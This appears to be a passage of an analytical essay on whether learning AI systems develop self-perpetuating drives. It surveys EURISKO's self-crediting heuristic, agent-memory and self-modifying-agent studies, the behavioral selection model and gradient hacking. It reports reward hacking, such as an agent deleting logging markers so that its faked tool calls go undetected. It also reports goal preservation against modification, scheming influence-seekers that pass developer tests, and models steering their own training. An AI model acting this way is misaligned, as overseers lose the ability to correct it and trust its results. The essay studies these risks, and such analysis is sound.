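We can judge whether the word "drive" is useful by asking whether it helps us predict anything that the mechanism alone doesn't. A good test is to block whatever a structure has been doing to stay in place.

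A structure that merely persists will carry on as before when it meets an obstacle, and will lose its position. One that shows selected persistence may cope, but only if its ancestors met similar obstacles. Otherwise it will fail, and any new solution will have to come from mutation among its relatives over later generations. A structure that plans can immediately find a way around an obstacle that neither it nor its ancestors have met.

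By this test, calling H59's behavior a drive adds nothing. "It adds its name to the list" already predicts everything it would do, including its failure once the list stopped mattering. The word is more useful for Tierra's hosts, because it groups different behaviors that have the same result and predicts more of them if new parasites appear. That prediction is about the population, and the drive belongs to the lineage more than to any single program, whereas for a planner the word applies to the individual.

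The objection therefore applies only to a loose use of "drive". The grades also matter in practice. A programmer can delete a structure that merely persists without further work. If she deletes a product of selection, she should expect others like it, since the conditions that produced it are still there. Only a planner might try to prevent the deletion.

### When the measure drifts and the goal stays put

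In each of these cases, the designer's stated goal stays the same, but some internal quantity becomes a worse measure of it. Lenat wanted valuable discoveries and used Worth to measure value. This worked while Worth rose mostly because of discoveries. Once false names could also raise it, Worth measured a mixture of discovery and self-credit, even though nobody had changed the formula.

Omohundro distinguishes corrupting a system's measure of utility from changing its goal. He argues that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions (the formal statement of what they value) from modification and their ways of measuring utility from corruption. He cites EURISKO's self-crediting rule as an early example of such corruption.

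Omohundro's chess machine, which counts its wins in memory, shows why the difference matters. To use invented figures, suppose it can win 10 games a day by playing, or raise the counter by 1,000 a day by writing to memory directly. If its goal is to win games, it predicts that a version of itself that tampers with the counter will win none, so it rejects the change and guards against it. If its goal is a high count, it predicts 1,000 a day from tampering and stops playing chess. The designer may have specified "win games of chess" for both machines, and they behave identically as long as neither can write to the counter directly. Omohundro thinks a machine that evolved without access to its own internals might well end up with the counter as its goal, because the counter and the wins would always have agreed during its evolution.

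EURISKO was neither of these machines. It had no overall model for comparing futures, and it ranked its heuristics by a number that one of them, H59, had inflated. If Lenat had removed the false names and recalculated the scores, H59 would have fallen in the ranking and the program would have gone back to favoring heuristics that had made real discoveries. EURISKO therefore had a corrupted measure rather than a new goal, since correcting the measure would have been enough to correct its behavior.

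The correction may take time, because a rule keeps some of its strength after the credit stops. In a classifier system, a parasitic rule that bids a tenth of its strength and receives nothing loses half its strength in about seven actions. A self-triggering rule that loses only a 1 per cent tax takes about ten times as long. In both cases the old behavior fades on its own, and neither rule does anything to prevent the repair.

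If an agent had acquired a new goal, correcting its measurements would not remove that goal. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters its utility function so that it loves burning them. The agent may already measure the number of books burned perfectly, and more accurate measurements would only help it burn books more efficiently. It would also resist being changed back, for the same reason it would have resisted the first change if it could.

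Whether an agent resists changes to its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. If it judges later events by its current goal, it will avoid changes to that goal. If it judges them by whatever goal it would have by then, its best plan is to adopt a goal that is always satisfied. An agent that ignores the effects of self-modification may change its goal by accident.

A corrupted measure could lead to a new goal. Omohundro considers systems made of parts that each have their own goals. The parts lose by fighting each other, which creates pressure towards a common goal, but one part may do better by taking over the whole and imposing its own values. If a bad measure helped a part gain that much control, and the part could plan, it would keep pursuing its own goals after the measure was fixed, now with accurate information.

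Nothing like this has happened in a classifier system or, as far as Lenat reports, in EURISKO. To show that it had, an experimenter would need to fix the measure, give the credit time to settle, and find that the system still worked towards the outcome the faulty measure had rewarded.

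## Do present-day AI systems meet the conditions?

An agent, a program that uses a language model to act through tools as well as produce text, can learn in two ways. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. After training, the agent can save written lessons, past episodes or pieces of code and add them to the model's input on later tasks. These saved items resemble classifiers and heuristics more than the weights do, because the agent can score, keep or delete each one separately.

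### Lessons with counters

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Qizheng Zhang, Changran Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a system that gives an agent a growing "playbook" of short entries. Each entry holds one strategy, fact or warning, along with counts of how often the system has marked it helpful or harmful. Three components maintain the playbook, and in the main experiments all three ran on the same language model. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context. The Reflector reads the attempt and its results, and tags entries as helpful, harmful or neutral. The Curator writes new entries, which ordinary code merges into the playbook. ACE also removes near-duplicates, and prunes old or little-used entries when the playbook outgrows a set limit.

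Entries vary, and the counters are a form of internal credit. The comparison with Holland's system is weakest on copying, because ACE keeps good entries but doesn't use them as parents for new ones. New entries come from the Reflector's reading of recent attempts. An entry with many helpful tags might outlast others, but it can't multiply, because ACE removes near-duplicates.

An entry can't edit its own counters, so H59's method wouldn't work. But the Reflector reads an entry's text while tagging it, so the wording may affect the tag. An entry that ends with "this rule is essential for every task" might collect more helpful tags than the same advice without that sentence. If the Curator sometimes produced emphatic wording, and entries with that wording received more helpful tags, they would tend to last longer even if nobody intended it.

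The Reflector could also credit an entry for successes the entry had nothing to do with. Suppose the agent succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks, and in one success out of five the Reflector wrongly credits a vague entry such as "check your work carefully". That entry gets 14 helpful tags, while a precise entry that turns failure into success on the four tasks where it applies gets only 4. How much this matters depends on how heavily the pruning relies on the counters.

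Qizheng Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, a set of simulated applications such as email and payments, where it raised the agent's average score from 42.4 to 57.2. ACE could do this without seeing any correct answers because running code shows whether the code worked. FiNER, a test of labeling terms in financial documents, provides no such signal. When ACE learned from FiNER questions as it went along, accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent without the answers but rose to 76.7 per cent with them. The researchers attribute such declines to misleading signals that pollute the playbook, although three other language models improved in the same setting.

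In another test, the researchers told the Reflector to give harmful advice at regular intervals. Accuracy on FiNER was 78.3 per cent with no harmful advice, 76.1 with harmful advice on every fifth step, and 66.7 with harmful advice on every step. Occasional bad entries did little damage. But these entries came from deliberate sabotage, and the results don't show whether they earned helpful tags or outlasted good ones, only how accurate the agent was.

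### An error that repeats itself

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harm that arises as agents learn from their own experience. In one experiment, a simulated customer-service agent saved its past episodes with their feedback and retrieved relevant ones when a new customer arrived. Its safety was stable at first, then collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then adopted the rule that refunds bring high ratings.

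A memory like this could support internal selection. If the agent retrieves a refund record, imitates it and saves the result, it has in effect copied the first record. Suppose the memory holds 95 ordinary records and 5 refund records. The agent imitates one at random for each customer and saves the new episode only if it is highly rated, as 90 per cent of refunds and 60 per cent of other episodes are. After roughly 500 customers, the ordinary records will have quadrupled to 380 and the refund records will have grown about eightfold to 40, raising the refund share from 5 to about 9.5 per cent.

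The real collapse came within about ten rounds of a single rating, which looks more like an ordinary error. The agent drew a bad general conclusion from one case and kept acting on it. The refund record also wasn't parasitic, because the refund itself had earned the rating. The external payoff was at fault, since a customer's rating doesn't measure everything the business wants. To show that refund records were spreading by gaining credit, an experimenter would have to trace which records prompted which refunds and compare the result with a run that saved no new records.

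Other results from Shao and colleagues don't settle this question. In one experiment, the researchers wrote memories by hand for 40 test cases, so no selection had taken place. Given these memories, several leading models chose actions in more than 60 per cent of cases that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the business. Without the memories, no model did so. In another experiment, a coding agent saved strategies over three rounds of programming tasks, and its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. The tasks didn't reward compliance with harmful requests, so the drop looks like a side effect of the saved text. An instruction to treat memories only as reference material raised the rate to 66.9 per cent.

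*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports further tests of agents that save highly rated episodes and retrieve them by similarity to the current task. An episode that resembles many tasks would be retrieved more often, an advantage much like that of a classifier with a broad condition. However, the tests measured the share of unsafe responses, not the spread of particular episodes.

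None of these studies tested directly for parasitic entries, for example by deleting highly rated entries one at a time.

### Copying whole agents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that copies whole agents. It starts with one coding agent, a Python program that calls a language model with fixed weights. At each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code to produce a child. The system then tests the child on programming problems and archives the child if it runs and can still edit code. High-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, but an agent's chances fall as it has more working children, which makes it harder for one lineage to take over.

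After 80 iterations, the best agent scored 50 per cent on problems from the SWE-bench coding test, up from 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a coding test that was not used in its evolution, it scored 28.9 per cent, compared with 14.2 for the original. The gain on Polyglot is good evidence that selection had improved real ability.

The system meets the first three conditions because agents vary, children inherit most of their parent's code, and scores affect who reproduces. An outside test assigns the credit, and the agents can't modify the code that chooses parents. Features within an agent have no scores of their own, so a useless feature can't take credit from a useful one, but it can still survive inside a successful agent, as inactive code does in genetic programming. Economy of Minds is closer to Holland's design because it pays individual agents and breeds from the rich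 ones.

A side experiment showed that an agent could also raise its score without serving the goal. The language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and invented the results without running the tool. Jenny Zhang and colleagues ran the system again to eliminate this fault. Their program added special markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool, and the scoring code counted markers in the model's own text as a sign of an invented tool call.

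One agent, node 96, scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly solving the problem. Another, node 114, got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the scoring code could no longer detect invented calls. As with H59, the change was to a record that the scoring code relied on, not to the scoring code itself. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible.

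Node 114 also resembles H59 in that its advantage appeared almost at once rather than building up over many generations. The agent may not have been trying to cheat. A comment in the altered code describes the change as a move to a structured format, which could have been ordinary tidying. Whatever the motive, a perfect score improves an agent's chance of being selected as a parent.

Other designs differ in how they assign credit and in how much the agents can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by scoring clades, each consisting of an agent and its descendants. This score may identify good ancestors, but it could also credit an agent for improvements that a descendant made. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, let agents edit the procedure they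 use to modify themselves. That doesn't necessarily let them edit the code that scores them, an ability that would be much closer to EURISKO's original weakness.

### Adjusting weights without bids

Training a network involves no auction and no copying of parts. For each weight, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how the loss, a measure of the network's error, would change if the weight rose slightly. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, a practice called weight decay:

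new weight = (1 − decay) × weight − step size × gradient

If part of the network has no effect on the loss, its gradient is zero and only weight decay changes its weights. With a decay of 0.0001 per step, the weights halve in about 6,900 steps. Without decay they stay the same, much like the strength of a classifier that never matches and is not taxed.

A useless part that interferes with the output shrinks faster. Suppose a network predicts a number by adding two signals, each with a weight of 0.5. One signal always equals the right answer and the other is random noise, so the best weights are 1 and 0. If each update closes a tenth of the gap on average, then after ten updates the useful signal's weight is about 0.83 and the noise's weight is about 0.17. Holland's scheme would have split the reward equally between two rules active on the same step.

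Gradients don't remove every unnecessary part, though. If both signals equal the right answer and start with the same weight, both weights settle at 0.5. Either signal could produce the right answer alone after a little retraining. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in a weight, not the effect of deleting a part and letting the others adjust.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions, comes closer to reward sharing. In a simple version, a successful attempt strengthens every action the model took, including irrelevant ones. Over many attempts, an irrelevant action gains nothing on average, because attempts without it succeed just as often. But if one part of the network always produces a useful action together with a harmless quirk, the reward strengthens both.

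### Patterns that cause their own selection

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that training selects among computations in a network, even though it copies nothing inside the network. They define a cognitive pattern as any computation that influences a model's actions, and its influence as roughly how much the probabilities of those actions would change without it. If training rewards a robot for picking up trash, it strengthens the pattern that makes the robot reach for trash. More generally, they expect training to favor patterns that gain influence through the behavior they cause.

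In this account, patterns are strengthened rather than copied. "Influence" doesn't mean power over people, and the trash-grabbing pattern gains influence without representing it. A pattern that chose actions by predicting how they would affect its own influence would be more worrying.

Their main example is a coding model that earns reward by passing tests and getting good grades from a second model that reviews its work. Several motivations could lead the model to earn the maximum reward. A reward-seeker aims at the reward itself. An influence-seeker aims to keep its influence over the model's later behavior. A schemer wants something else in the long run, such as paperclips, and seeks influence as a means to it. A collection of narrower habits, perhaps one for each kind of reward, could also lead the model to earn the maximum.

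The motivation the developers wanted may do worse than all of these. If 3 of 100 tests contain mistakes, a model that writes the correct program passes 97, while a model that aims only to pass tests can pass all 100. Training then favors the second model. An error in the external payoff would have the same effect in a classifier system. But tampering with a record doesn't always help. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a pattern that tries to raise the reward number in a log file. The pattern gains no influence by editing the log if training uses the reward stored elsewhere. H59, by contrast, gained because the program calculated Worth from the list that H59 altered.

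Developers' checks add another round of selection, among whole models. Developers might offer a model high reward for harmful behavior to see whether it cares only about reward. A reward-seeker accepts and reveals itself, but an influence-seeker refuses because it expects developers to remove it if it accepts. The test may therefore leave influence-seekers in place.

The argument mostly combines existing ideas, and its evidence is indirect. Mallen and Shlegeris cite a model trained by Anthropic researchers that exploits flawed rewards in coding but behaves well in conversation, which fits the patchwork, and Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that schemes on rare occasions to protect values such as animal welfare. Neither example shows an influence-seeking pattern displacing others during training. Mallen and Shlegeris also concede that many current models probably finish training without using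 tricks that would have earned more reward, because the models never tried them and training can't strengthen an action that never occurs.

Unused tendencies may also fade. A schemer might only pursue reward throughout training, so the parts that would make it act differently elsewhere would have no effect on its score. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that those parts may atrophy, leaving a simple reward-seeker. This is the zero-gradient case again, and it makes a hidden drive less likely to survive unless the same parts also help the model score well.

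When several motivations produce the same behavior in training, reward can't distinguish between them, but *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) warns that they may lead to very different behavior later. The outcome then depends on other tendencies of training, such as a bias toward patterns that are simple or quick to compute. Some people argue that schemers are likely because so many long-term goals would lead to scheming. A commenter on the original essay objected that counting goals proves nothing without explaining which ones networks tend to learn. This is a serious gap in the argument, because gradient descent may not easily find any of those goals, however many there are.

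Oliver Habryka, another commenter, pointed out that the model omits reflection, which he expects to be one of the main influences on the motives of powerful AI systems. The follow-up essay accepts this criticism. Another difficulty, which Mallen and Shlegeris had already acknowledged, is that early training may determine what a model tries later. A model caught using a crude trick, for example, may never discover a subtle version that would have been rewarded.

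An influence-seeker represents its own future influence, so it would show planned persistence as soon as it appeared. The model therefore doesn't depend on self-perpetuating traits building up over many rounds, and it offers little support for the claim that they do. This might change if every running copy of an AI could read and write a shared memory, because an idea stored there could spread by affecting what the copies wrote next. Mallen and Shlegeris call current discussion of such processes quite speculative.

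### Can part of a network steer its own training?

Gradient hacking is a more active possibility. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* describes it as a hypothetical case in which a model becomes aware of its training and tries to influence the training to serve its own objective. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* starts from the picture of an agent inside a larger network. The agent changes how the loss depends on the weights, so that lowering the loss also serves the agent's objective.

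Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed an early example that he no longer endorses. The model checks whether its objective is still intact and performs extremely badly if it isn't, which is supposed to stop training from changing the objective. A simplified calculation shows one reason this is hard to do. Suppose training should move a weight w from 0 to 1, and another part of the network adds a penalty whenever w leaves 0:

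loss = (1 − w)² + c × w²

Here c, the strength of the penalty, starts at 1. But c is also a weight that training can adjust, and once w has moved, reducing c lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, c falls to about 0.03 after 30 updates, and w rises to about 0.81. Training removes most of the defense because the defense made the network perform worse.

Attempts to build a working example have also failed. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) reports that its author spent a reasonable amount of time trying to construct small gradient hackers by hand, without success, and allows that the difficulty may reflect a lack of creativity. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarizes a long group discussion in which participants tried to do the same in real models and found neither a good example nor a proof that none could exist. These failures are evidence that the task is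 hard for people to do by hand, but weaker evidence about what a very capable model could do.

In reinforcement learning, a model has a simpler way to affect its training, because training can't reinforce an action the model never tries. Commenters on the behavioral selection essay discussed whether a model could protect its values by avoiding certain actions. The essay's author replied that this works only if the protective pattern already controls the model's behavior completely, and that the pattern would probably have had to pursue reward to gain that control. If other patterns sometimes produce the avoided action and it earns a high reward, training strengthens them and weakens the protective pattern.
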